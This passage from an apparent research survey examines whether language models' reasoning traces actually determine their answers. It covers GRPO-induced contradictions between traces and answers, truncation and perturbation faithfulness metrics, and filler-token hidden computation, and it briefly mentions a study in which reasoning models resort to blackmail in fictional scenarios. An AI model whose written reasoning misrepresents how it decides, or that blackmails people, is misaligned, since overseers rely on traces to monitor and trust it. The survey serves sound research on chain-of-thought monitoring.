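Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but right answers with contradictory traces rose by 4.5 points, so right answers with consistent traces hardly became more common.

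Most of the increase in contradictions came after accuracy had nearly stopped improving. Right answers with consistent traces rose to 51.2% of responses between steps 20 and 30, then fell. Contradictory right answers made up only about 2% of responses early on, so total accuracy must already have been about 53% at that point. The overall contradiction rate was still 6% at step 60 and reached 19% by step 140. This timing fits the view that reasoning can drift when the reward no longer depends on it.

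The increase appeared on all five benchmarks, but its size varied. Correct answers that contradicted the reasoning rose from 1.4% to 8.6% of responses on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, but only from 2.2% to 4.2% on MMMU-Pro, which covers many subjects. A 3-billion-parameter version of the model started with a higher rate than the larger one, and its rate also rose. In a separate comparison, 8.2% of responses contained contradictions after training on the same image data, so the 19% figure may not be typical even for this model and dataset.

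### Most of the contradictory answers were wrong

At the end of training, about a third of the contradictory responses had the right answer (6.2% out of 19%), compared with about 59% of the other responses. Hard questions may cause both contradictions and errors, so this does not show that contradicting the trace made the answers worse. The gap does make it less clear that contradictions spread because they earn reward. But it can't settle the question, because GRPO reinforces behaviour that accompanies success among responses to the same question, and these figures pool different questions.

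*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in Video-R1-7B, a video model that other researchers had trained with a variant of GRPO. On MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, 18.4% of the model's responses combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, while only 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a right answer. If these figures are accurate, the model would have received more reward if its answers had followed its reasoning more closely. The figures also imply that about half of its wrong answers came after correct reasoning, which seems high and may partly reflect generous judging of the reasoning.

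The result contrasts with *CORA*, which found that when the trace and answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. Which of the two is right more often probably depends on the model and the task.

Huang and colleagues argue that both kinds of mismatch give GRPO a misleading signal. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, α is the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and β is the chance of a right answer after an incorrect one. Wrong answers after correct traces lower α, while right answers after incorrect traces raise β. Both changes narrow the gap between α and β, which could weaken the pressure that would otherwise have kept the traces correct, even when most mismatched responses receive no reward.

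### Judged consistency before and after GRPO

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already been trained with SFT to imitate worked reasoning about images and videos, and trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each trace agreed with its answer, and human experts checked 50 responses per benchmark. MathVista, like WeMath, contains visual mathematics problems.

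| Benchmark and judge | Consistent before GRPO | Consistent after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, GPT-4o-mini | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| MathVista, human experts | 88% | 82% |
| MMVU, GPT-4o-mini | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| MMVU, human experts | 86% | 82% |

Consistency between the reasoning and the answer fell in all four comparisons, but only slightly. In samples of 50, the experts' figures differ by only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU. Most of the mismatches were already there before GRPO began, so SFT on example traces had not tightly linked the trace to the answer either. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4% on MathVista but fell from 61.3% to 60.8% on MMVU. The training included a bonus for right answers in responses of 320 to 512 tokens, so it was not purely outcome-only, though there is no obvious reason why that bonus would favour contradictions.

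Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) report a much lower consistency rate in *GRPO-CARE*. They used first-person videos of everyday activities and asked which action the person should take next, with options drawn from the same video. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on familiar settings rose from 38.4% to 52.3%, but its traces and answers were consistent only 57.9% of the time. In one response about golf, the model suggested moving the ball to the tee in its trace, but answered that the person should hit the ball with the club.

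The judge, GPT-4.1, assessed whether the reasoning gave enough support for the answer. A vague or incomplete trace can fail that test without supporting any other answer, so the 42% of traces that failed did not all necessarily contradict their answers. Consistency was poor after GRPO, but Chen and colleagues report no consistency rate for the original model, so their result does not show whether GRPO made it worse.

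### Shuffling the answer options

Huang and colleagues ran a second test, on three video benchmarks, whose result seems to point the other way. They kept the video and the model's original trace, shuffled the answer options, and asked the model to answer again. The model passed if it chose the same option as before, even if that option's letter had changed.

| Benchmark | Same option before GRPO | Same option after GRPO |
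|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% |
| VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% |

Agreement rose on all three benchmarks, although the judge had rated traces and answers as less consistent after GRPO. This is probably because of how the traces ended. Huang and colleagues note that traces learned through SFT often finish with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". Suppose a trace about a cooking video concludes that the cook will add salt next, which is option C. After the options are shuffled, salt is option A and sugar is option C. A model that uses the content of the trace will choose A and pass, but one that copies the letter will choose C and fail, even though it relied entirely on the trace's last line.

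A low score can therefore mean that the model depends heavily on the wrong part of its trace. The very low scores fit this explanation. Random guessing among four options would produce agreement about 25% of the time, so a rate of 5.9% suggests that the old letter was misleading the model.

A higher score could also reflect either a stronger or a weaker link between trace and answer. After GRPO, the model may have relied more on the content of its traces, or the traces may have named a letter less often. The model may also have relied less on its traces and chosen its answers from the video. A model that ignored its trace completely would pass every time if it always reached the same answer from the video. Deleting the final letter from each trace before shuffling would remove one source of ambiguity.

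### When the same thought leads to different answers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, had a 3-billion-parameter model write four thoughts for each question and four separate answers after each thought. They calculated each thought's advantage by comparing the average reward of its four answers with the averages for the other thoughts, and each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of all sixteen answers to the question. They counted a thought and an answer as inconsistent if one had a positive advantage and the other a negative one. This is a different measurement from whether the reasoning contradicts the answer.

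Suppose the sixteen answers have an average reward of 0.5, and the four that follow one thought have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The thought's average is 0.7, so its advantage is positive, but the last answer's advantage is negative. This definition counts the thought and that answer as inconsistent, even if nothing in the thought conflicts with the answer.

The inconsistency rate was 25.65% when the model predicted the path of a robot arm and 24.83% when it located objects in images. In both tasks, the model was prompted not to state an answer or conclusion in its thought, so there was usually no stated conclusion for the answer to contradict. The rates reflect how much the quality of an answer can vary after the same thought. Because there is only one rate for each task, they do not show whether the mismatch grew during training.

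The answers varied in mathematics too. In 46.6% of cases, the four answers that followed the same thought included both right and wrong ones. However, the prompt required all calculations to come after the thought, so the thought contained only a plan for solving the problem. Many of the wrong answers may have come from arithmetic mistakes after a good plan.

### The contrast with text-only mathematics

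In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' solutions to text-only math problems from MATH-500 with reference solutions. For every model they tested, it was extremely rare for sound reasoning to accompany a wrong answer or for flawed reasoning to accompany a right one.

They found the opposite in preference judging, where a model writes a critique of two responses and says which is better. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 26.1% came with a flawed critique. The rate was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for this task. Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. A model can pick the better of two responses through invalid reasoning, but it rarely reaches the right number in a mathematics problem that way.

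This finding limits how far one can generalise from the image and video studies, but it concerns flawed reasoning rather than contradiction. A critique can give bad reasons for preferring the first response and then choose that response, so its reasoning is flawed but consistent with its answer. The method also counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human critique, so it may have penalised some valid points that the human had not mentioned. The comparison is also between models rather than stages of training.

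Flawed traces can also be common in text-only mathematics. Ding and colleagues found that, throughout a GRPO run, about 30% of right answers had flawed traces. MATH-500 is fairly easy for current models, and the rate is probably higher on problems that a model finds difficult.

Jia and colleagues provide more direct evidence on contradictions. They trained the same initial image model with GRPO on GSM8K's text-only arithmetic problems and had the judge inspect 500 training responses at each checkpoint. The judge found contradictions in at most 0.4% of them. When they trained on image questions instead, the judge found contradictions in 6.2% to 10.8% of responses, and 2.4% to 5.6% of the inspected responses were contradictory but still earned more than half the reward.

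The effect of the arithmetic training carried over to the five image benchmarks, where contradictions fell from 5.0% of responses to 3.4% and accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. Outcome-only GRPO can therefore improve accuracy while making contradictions less common. This is probably because the model needed written steps for the arithmetic and had no options to guess from, so it usually earned reward by giving the result its trace had reached. The result supports the view that training preserves the link between trace and answer where the task requires it.

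### Lucky answers

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to earn reward after bad reasoning. Let p be the probability of a correct trace, and suppose that a correct trace always leads to the right answer while an incorrect one leads to a random choice among N options. The share of right answers that are lucky is then:

((1 − p) / N) / (p + (1 − p) / N)

If p is 0.5, the share is 33% with two options, 20% with four, and 0.1% with a thousand equally plausible answers.

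Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, tested how question format affects reinforcement learning on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Training improved accuracy by 5.6 points when the problems were multiple-choice and by 12.0 points when they were open-ended. They conclude that answers that are correct by luck weaken the training signal. This is plausible, although guessing also raises the starting score on multiple-choice questions and leaves less room for improvement.

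A list of options can also cause contradictions directly. If the options are 10, 15, 20 and 25 and the model calculates 11 in its trace, it has to redo its work or choose an answer that the trace does not support. Jia and colleagues observed models picking the nearest option in such cases. They also saw models settle on one option's content in the trace, then answer with another option's letter.

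Yet contradictions became more common on open-ended questions too.

| Question type | Contradictory before training | Contradictory after training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice (1,990 questions) | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| Open-ended (510 questions) | 1.8% | 14.7% |

The rate rose 14.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 12.9 on open-ended ones. On the open-ended questions, the model often derived one result and then boxed a different number without any new derivation. Answer options can explain why the rate was higher on multiple-choice questions both times it was measured, but they explain little of the increase, unless the model learned a habit from multiple-choice training questions and carried it over to open-ended ones.

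### A direct path from the image

A model may also be able to answer from an image or video without using its trace. Chen and colleagues think GRPO improved their model's perception of the videos more than its reasoning. The trained model began its traces much as the original model did, but it attended more to important objects, sometimes including ones the trace did not mention. If better perception changes the answer but not the trace, the two will disagree more often.

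The contrast between image training and GSM8K training is consistent with this, but Jia and colleagues warn that the two datasets differ in more than the presence of images. The tasks and the rewards for correct answers also differ. Training on text-only multiple-choice questions and on open-ended image questions would help separate the effects.

A direct path does not have to produce contradictions. In the loan experiment, the model could often apply the hidden rule without a reasoning trace, yet its written reasoning agreed with its recommendations. A direct path also doesn't easily explain why most contradictory answers were wrong, since a model that overrides its trace because it can see the answer in the image should usually be right. It may better explain the contradictory answers that earned reward than the larger number that did not.

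### Traces that the drift penalty holds in place

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Most of that penalty falls on the reasoning trace, because the trace has many more tokens than a multiple-choice answer. The penalty can therefore discourage the model from changing its reasoning while leaving it fairly free to change its answers.

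Removing the penalty raised consistency from 57.9% to 70.0%. Accuracy on the hardest set of questions, which covered unfamiliar tasks and places, rose from 46.7% to 51.3%. Another pair of runs penalised drift from a slowly updated copy of the model, but only in the more accurate responses. Calculating the penalty separately for the trace and the answer, instead of for the whole response, raised consistency from 61.7% to 76.8%.

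The reward for answers was the same in all these runs, so it cannot by itself determine how often the trace and answer agree. Jia and colleagues also used a drift penalty, which may have contributed to the contradictions they found. However, contradictions did not increase markedly when they trained with the same penalty on image questions and added rewards for reasoning quality.

### Errors by the judge

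Some apparent contradictions are mistakes by the judge model. Jia and colleagues checked its decisions by hand and found two recurring errors. The first occurred when the answer options appeared only in the image. If the trace discussed a red triangle and the model answered "B", a judge given only the text could not tell that B was the red triangle. The second occurred when a response gave a provisional answer and later changed it with a brief correction. People often accepted the later answer as the model's real conclusion, but the judge compared the final answer with the earlier one.

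The judge's errors could make contradictions appear to increase only if they became more frequent as the model's writing changed, for instance because the model revised its answers more often. Errors involving option letters cannot explain the rise on open-ended questions, which have no such letters. Errors involving late revisions might explain part of it, because these revisions were among the most common mismatches on those questions.

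Other checks suggest that automatic judges give roughly the right overall rates. In the self-consistency study, Wang and colleagues had people and two language models look for unfaithful reasoning behind right answers on six benchmarks. On average, people found it in 25 out of 100 cases, OpenAI's o3-mini in 22 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23. The gap was larger on MathVision, a difficult set of visual mathematics problems, where people found 64 cases and the models found 55 and 57. This test looked for flawed reasoning rather than contradictions, and the people and models may have reached similar totals by flagging different responses. Having people label responses from several points in the same training run would show how much of the rise from 5% to 19% is real.

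## How truncation and perturbation tests measure whether reasoning is used

Truncation tests cut a reasoning trace short, and perturbation tests alter its content, to see whether the answer changes. A model can use its trace and still give the same answer, because it may have reached that answer before the point where the trace was cut or altered, or it may have corrected the change.

### Four tests from 2023

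Many later tests build on four that Lanham, Chen and colleagues described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They studied a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and then answered a separate request for the most likely option. Each test addresses a different way in which a trace could mislead its readers:

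- Early answering: The researchers cut the trace after each sentence and have the model answer. If it already gives its usual answer, it may have settled on that answer before writing the rest.
- Added mistakes: A language model rewrites one sentence so that it contains a mistake, and the tested model continues from there. If the answer stays the same, the tested model may be ignoring what it writes.
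- Filler tokens: A row of dots replaces the whole trace. If the dots help as much as the trace did, the benefit comes from extra computation and not from the words.
- Paraphrasing: A language model that has not seen the question rewords the start of the trace, and the tested model continues. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that people could not see.

For early answering and added mistakes, the team plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. Each dependence score in the table is the area above that curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

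| Questions | Score, early answering | Score, added mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

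How much the same model depended on its traces varied widely by task. The trace changed more than 60% of its answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks.

These tests measure whether a trace affects the answer, not whether it improves it. How much the model depended on its traces did not closely match how much they helped. On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one point, yet the model depended on them more than it did on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, traces had some influence and made the answers worse.

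Multiple-choice options can also hide the effect of an added mistake. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The added mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. If it had picked the nearest option, 7.2%, the test would have counted the answer as unchanged even though the mistake had altered the calculation.

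The dots did not raise accuracy, so Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why traces helped. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cautioned that later models might differ, and some do. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler text raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without reasoning. A recent model may therefore benefit from the extra computation that a trace allows without using the trace's content.

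Paraphrasing a model's reasoning hardly changed its accuracy in 2023, which suggested that the wording held no hidden information. But in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found that paraphrasing reduced accuracy in newer reasoning models. This was probably because it removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", not because it destroyed a hidden code. The models then continued in the paraphrase's confident style. About 15% of sentences in their normal traces expressed doubt, compared with 8% of those they wrote after a paraphrase.

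### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, such as a fall in the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. CIR, the score that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues use, is based on probabilities instead. To calculate it for one trace of T tokens, they:

1. take the model's own final answer, whether it is right or wrong
2. keep only the first k tokens of the trace, force the model to answer, and record p_k, the probability it gives to that same answer
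3. compare p_k with p_T, the answer's probability after the full trace
4. repeat this for every k from 1 to T and average the results.

The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes: the model gives that answer or it does not. The formulas are:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS(p, r) = H((p + r) / 2) − (H(p) + H(r)) / 2

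H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a two-way outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.2 at some cut and 0.9 after the full trace. The average is 0.55, and H(0.55) is 0.993. H(0.2) is 0.722 and H(0.9) is 0.469, which average 0.595. The divergence is 0.993 − 0.595, or about 0.397.

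The next table applies this to three traces, each cut at only four points to keep the arithmetic short.

| Answer's probability at each cut | Divergence from the full trace | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.397, 0.397, 0.397, 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.004, 0.004, 0.004, 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.397, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the model needed the last quarter of its trace to reach the answer. In the middle row, the answer was already likely at the first cut, and the rest of the trace barely affected it.

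In the bottom row, the second quarter of the trace raised the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, so the model clearly used it, but the answer was settled after that. Its CIR of 0.10 is therefore below 0.15, the threshold that Yu and colleagues used for low CIR. If the model had kept checking its work, so that only one cut in a hundred came before the decisive step, the CIR would have been 0.004, almost the same as for the trace in the middle row. A low CIR therefore does not prove that the model didn't use its trace.

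The order of the values does not affect the score either. A trace with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 also scores 0.10, although the probability of the answer started high, fell sharply and then recovered. The average does not distinguish the two cases, but a plot of the probabilities would.

*Drop the Act* (2026) instead records the commitment point, the earliest step after which a forced answer is correct. In the bottom row, that would be the second cut, assuming the answer is right. The method labels all later steps performative, but the commitment point shows only when the answer became available, and the steps before it may have produced that answer.

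Different measures of timing can also give different results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between two such measures across 56 model-benchmark combinations. The first measured how often the model was confident of its answer by the middle of the trace, and the second measured how closely its internal commitment to an answer coincided with the answer's appearance in the text.

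CIR also tends to be higher for longer traces. For the smallest model that Yu and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, CIR had a correlation of 0.7 with trace length. Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here" for one puzzle, a phrase from the prompt template. A low CIR can therefore come from a missing trace or an unused one, and telling them apart requires checking the trace's length.

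### Whether another model can follow the trace

SR, the other score that Yu and colleagues use, measures how well another language model can follow the trace. They first delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace, then have GPT-4o-mini read the trace twice, once with the question and once without it. They instruct it to follow the reasoning exactly, add no outside knowledge, and report that it found no answer if the trace does not lead to one. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The score for a task is the average over many traces.

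In the example about Maya's pens, deleting the answer from "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19" leaves "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 =". The second model can finish this with or without the question, so SR is 1. If the trace says only "I need to work out how many pens are left", the second model might get 19 with the question but can't get it from the trace alone, so SR is 0. As written, the formula would also give 1 if the second model found no answer either time, so such cases have to count as failures for the score to make sense.

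SR is lenient. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can score well without containing every necessary step. It can also score well by repeating the question, because the second model then has the question both times. They therefore designed a stricter version, SR−, which also deletes any paraphrase of the question. This matters most when SR is part of the training reward, since the model could otherwise learn to earn that reward by copying the question.

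Using GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini as the second model made little difference, with the two sets of scores correlating at 0.97. But both models come from OpenAI, so the same traces may be easy for both to follow.

SR can't show whether the original model used its trace, because the test doesn't involve that model. If a trace ends in 21 but the original model answers 19, SR could still be 1, since the second model would answer 21 both times. For the same reason, a low SR does not mean that the trace went unused.

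### Replacing one step at a time

CIR shows how the answer develops over the whole trace, but not what each step contributes. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replace one step with an irrelevant fact and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. They use this measure to choose training examples, but it also works as a test on its own.

Their facts come from a collection of about 350,000 arithmetic equations and general statements. For each step, a program finds the most closely related group of facts and picks the fact in it that least resembles the step. The model rewrites this fact in the style of its own trace and continues from there. The step's score is:

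s = log P(a ∣ q, original trace) − log P(a ∣ q, changed trace)

Here a is the model's original answer and the logarithm is natural. In Maya's case, "143 − 61 = 82" might replace "4 × 6 = 24". If the probability of 19 then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of s means the replacement made the original answer eˢ times less likely.

This score depends on the ratio between the probabilities, not the difference. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both score 0.69, although only the first is likely to change the model's answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.18 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Very high scores are also suspect, and Swaroop and colleagues discard traces that score above 8 because these are typically incoherent.

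They also calculated the score in two other ways. One keeps all the original steps after the replaced one, and the other deletes that step and everything after it. The table gives average scores for two models that they trained only on final answers. SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

| Model and questions | Replace a step, rewrite the rest | Replace a step, keep the rest | Delete the step and the rest |
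|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Deletion has the largest effect, probably because it removes all later steps, often including the line that states the result. Keeping the later steps usually gives the lowest score because one of them may already contain the result. Rewriting them lets the error spread but also gives the model a chance to recover, which may explain why the order was reversed for Mistral on SVAMP. Scores from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and questions.

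### Information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that apply to any task, with no need to design a mistake or a hint for it. They start from the mediated and direct paths, and set three conditions for a trace that faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the question adds little information about the answer.
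- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency much as Yu and colleagues measure SR, by giving the trace to another model and calculating the uncertainty in that model's prediction of the answer. For the other two conditions, their main method uses gradients to calculate how strongly a tiny change to the model's numerical representation of each input token would affect the answer's probability. The necessity score is the trace's share of the total. The question's share measures the direct path, so a lower share indicates a more complete trace.

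Suppose a question has 50 tokens with a sensitivity of 0.06 each, and the trace has 300 tokens with a sensitivity of 0.02 each. The totals are 3 and 6. If the answer's own tokens add 1, the trace accounts for 60% of the total and the question for 30%. Each question token matters three times as much as a trace token, but the trace has a larger share because it is longer. A change in this score during training could therefore partly reflect a change in length.

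Another method uses masks to stop the answer's tokens from drawing directly on either the question or the trace, then measures how far the answer's probabilities shift. These results were less reliable because, when a model was almost certain of its answer, the score for the direct path varied erratically with the small remaining uncertainty.

Another limitation of masking the question is that the model has already read it while writing the trace, so its internal states at the trace's tokens may contain information that the words do not express. *Reading Between the Dots* found that in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, information from the question reached the answer through the positions of meaningless filler tokens. Masking the question would leave this route open, so the answer could appear to depend on the written reasoning even if the trace contained only filler.

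These measures are all hard to check because, as Lanham and colleagues pointed out, there is no independent record of how a model reached its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Qwen's traces also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but they scored lower than DeepSeek's on the mask-based measure of necessity. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of getting the order right by luck. Whether a model acknowledges a hint is also a different question from whether its answer depends on the trace.

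### Unfamiliar input

In training, the model normally finishes its reasoning before it answers, but a forced early answer may cut the trace off in the middle of a sentence or number. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question. If so, some of the apparent dependence on the reasoning would come from the format, as it may have with the loan model.

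Forced answers can also make a model seem less dependent on its trace than it is. If the trace stops at "24 − 5 =", the model can do the subtraction internally. A correct answer then shows that the model didn't need the rest of the trace, but not that it didn't use the rest when it was there. With the full trace, it may still copy the written result instead of computing it again.

Inserted text can be unfamiliar to the model too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. These sentences were written by hand, or came from another model or from the same model's traces in different contexts. They usually had little effect on the outcome.

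They then had the model continue from the same point many times, and kept continuations in which it expressed the desired idea in its own words. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own sentences. A perturbation test with artificial text may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its trace. But this evidence comes from decisions in fictional scenarios, and the effect may be smaller in mathematics.

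### Repaired errors

A model that keeps its answer after a planted error may have ignored the error or corrected it. These mean nearly opposite things, because a model has to take account of an error to correct it openly. In one test by von Recum and colleagues, a trace about a two-digit number contained a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. Its answer did not change, but the inserted text clearly affected what it wrote next.

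Perturbing a step sometimes lengthens the trace without changing the final answer, so a test that checks only the answer would miss the effect. When von Recum and colleagues replaced a step with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia, the reasoning model QwQ-32B usually still solved the problem, but its traces became 167% longer on average. Models not trained for long reasoning can also recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found recovery in every model tested, although most of them lost some accuracy.

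Even with the full text, it can be hard to tell whether a model ignored an error or corrected it. When Jia and Mu had a judge model classify the responses that did not follow a planted error, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. But two people who labelled 500 responses always agreed on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. The rate of wrong answers is therefore more reliable than the split between ignored and corrected errors.

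The position of an error also affects the result. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors a quarter of the way through the trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. A late error has fewer steps after it to affect, and the steps before it may already contain most of the solution. Two studies that insert errors at different points could therefore get different rates from the same model.

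Macar and colleagues found that models often wrote a removed idea again later in the trace, so they kept removing it until it stopped coming back before comparing outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important after a single removal, but sentences that set out a plan stood out as the most influential once the removed ideas stayed out.

Redundant steps cause a similar problem. If a trace calculates 24 − 5 = 19 and then checks that 19 + 5 = 24, removing either step may leave the answer unchanged because the other still contains the result. Both steps would score close to zero even if the model relied on the pair. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tested traces step by step and found that a few influential steps were often scattered among many with minimal effect. It acknowledges that its method may not capture every causal route. Removing several steps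 at once would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the trace.

### Missing content and false content

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses separate tests for whether a model needs its reasoning trace and whether it will follow a false one. The first test replaces the trace with three dots, and the second supplies a trace containing a mistake that implies the opposite answer.

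A model can pass either test and fail the other. With Maya's pens, a model might answer 19 when the trace contains only dots, but 21 when the trace ends in "24 − 5 = 21". It doesn't need the trace to answer correctly, but an error in the trace changes its answer. Another model might fail without a trace but correct the false subtraction when given one, so it needs written reasoning but doesn't accept every line of it. Llama-3.1-8B came close to the first pattern on MMLU and the second on GSM8K.

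The planted error also has to be relevant to the solution. Jia and Mu found that changed numbers often misled a model on arithmetic problems but had less effect on logic and counting questions, where it could treat them as noise. A low rate of wrong answers may therefore mean that the error had little relevance. Replacing the entire trace with one from another question is a stronger test, but the model may recognise the mismatch.

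### Use at test time and value during training

All these tests measure a model at one point in its training, so they can't show whether writing traces helped it learn the task. Showing that requires a comparison with models that never wrote traces, like the one Yu and colleagues made. Even a high CIR doesn't show that traces helped, since a model may come to depend on its trace only because training always provided one, even though it could have learned to answer equally well without it.

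## Do answers depend less on the reasoning after training? The truncation evidence

Outcome-only training has no consistent effect on how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning trace. In the broadest comparison of one model before and after training, dependence decreased on about half the tasks. Most researchers who report stronger dependence started from a different kind of model, measured something else, or compared models that differ in other ways besides their training.

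### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of their 40 ReasoningGym tasks. At the start and end of each run, they measured CIR (their truncation score) and SR (their test of whether another model can follow the trace). They chose tasks that the original model sometimes got right and preferred tasks with many possible answers, where lucky guesses are rarer.

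CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues take a final CIR near zero to mean that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it wrote the trace. That is the most likely explanation for many of these tasks, but not the only possible one.

Scores fell on slightly fewer than half the tasks, which is better evidence that training doesn't reliably raise them than that it generally lowers them. Counting only the falls also understates how often answers depended weakly on the reasoning, because a score that starts near zero has little room to fall. Tasks that started low rarely improved. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, where 1 would mean that the tasks kept exactly the same order.

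Gains in accuracy were not significantly correlated with gains in CIR (correlation 0.17), but accuracy and SR tended to rise together (correlation 0.57). CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. That percentage fits 17 of 27 tasks, which would leave 13 tasks with larger gains and no fall in SR.

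Advanced geometry was one of the tasks that improved. After training, the model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross, and its answer depended on them. On the matrix puzzles, by contrast, the model gave better answers after emptier traces. According to a judge model, traces with high CIR or SR were generally more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations.

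### Other models, and harder mathematics

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and with Llama-3.2-3B. All three models also had low CIR and SR on some tasks, and the smallest ended with low scores on both for most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher SR on more tasks, but its CIR stayed near zero on some of them. Its traces had become easier for an outsider to follow, but the model did not always rely on them.

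The link between accuracy and the two scores also varied with size.

| Model | Correlation of accuracy gain with CIR gain | Correlation of accuracy gain with SR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

The correlations for the largest model may be weak partly because it had little room to improve. Yu and colleagues had picked the tasks to suit the 3-billion-parameter model, and the larger one already did fairly well on them.

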